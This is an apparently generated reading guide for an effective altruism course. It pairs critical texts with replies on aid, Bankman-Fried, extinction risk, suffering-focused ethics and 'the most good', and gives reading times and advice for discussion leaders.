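The list below has eleven texts on five questions. It leaves out Nielsen and Srinivasan, whose work newcomers are likely to come across anyway, and *Doing EA Better*, which is too long for a beginner. The reading times are rough estimates and add up to just under four hours.

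| Question | Read first | Then read | Minutes | Difficulty | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can aid do harm that trials miss? | Deaton's reply to Singer in *Boston Review* | Singer's response to his critics | 5 + 10 | Easy | A project can save lives and still weaken a government |
| What did leaders know about Bankman-Fried? | Robinson's summary of the Mintz investigation | TIME on the repeated warnings | 5 + 15 | Easy | Leaders can be unaware of a fraud and still have had reason to distrust the man |
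| How much is it worth to prevent extinction? | Thorstad's Forum post on three mistakes | Bentham's Bulldog's reply | 20 + 15 | Medium, with some arithmetic | An estimate can depend almost entirely on how safe later centuries will be |
| Can happiness make up for suffering? | Gloor's case for suffering-focused ethics, then Ord's essay against negative utilitarianism | Vinding's point-by-point critique of Ord | 20 + 30 + 45 | Medium, then hard | Both negative and classical utilitarians must accept something that most people find terrible |
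| Is there such a thing as "the most good"? | Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* | Chappell's *Why Not Effective Altruism?* | 30 + 35 | Hard | Rejecting a total of all goods may still leave room to compare ways of helping |

Critics' arguments about Bankman-Fried and about suffering have not been answered. The published findings of the Mintz investigation do not explain why MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. Without Vinding's critique, a reader would not learn that several of Ord's objections to negative utilitarianism also count against classical utilitarianism.

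Singer's response does not settle whether aid weakens governments, and the discussion leader should say so. Bentham's Bulldog's reply to Thorstad raises the worry about small probabilities again, so it works best with a group that has already discussed Pascal's mugger.

A course could use each pair in the week that covers its subject, so that Deaton follows bed nets and Thorstad follows longtermism. Ord's essay discusses killing and early death, so it is better read for a group session than alone. Someone with only 90 minutes could read the first three pairs and Gloor, and leave Ord, Vinding, Crary and Chappell until they are deciding whether to take the pledge or change career.
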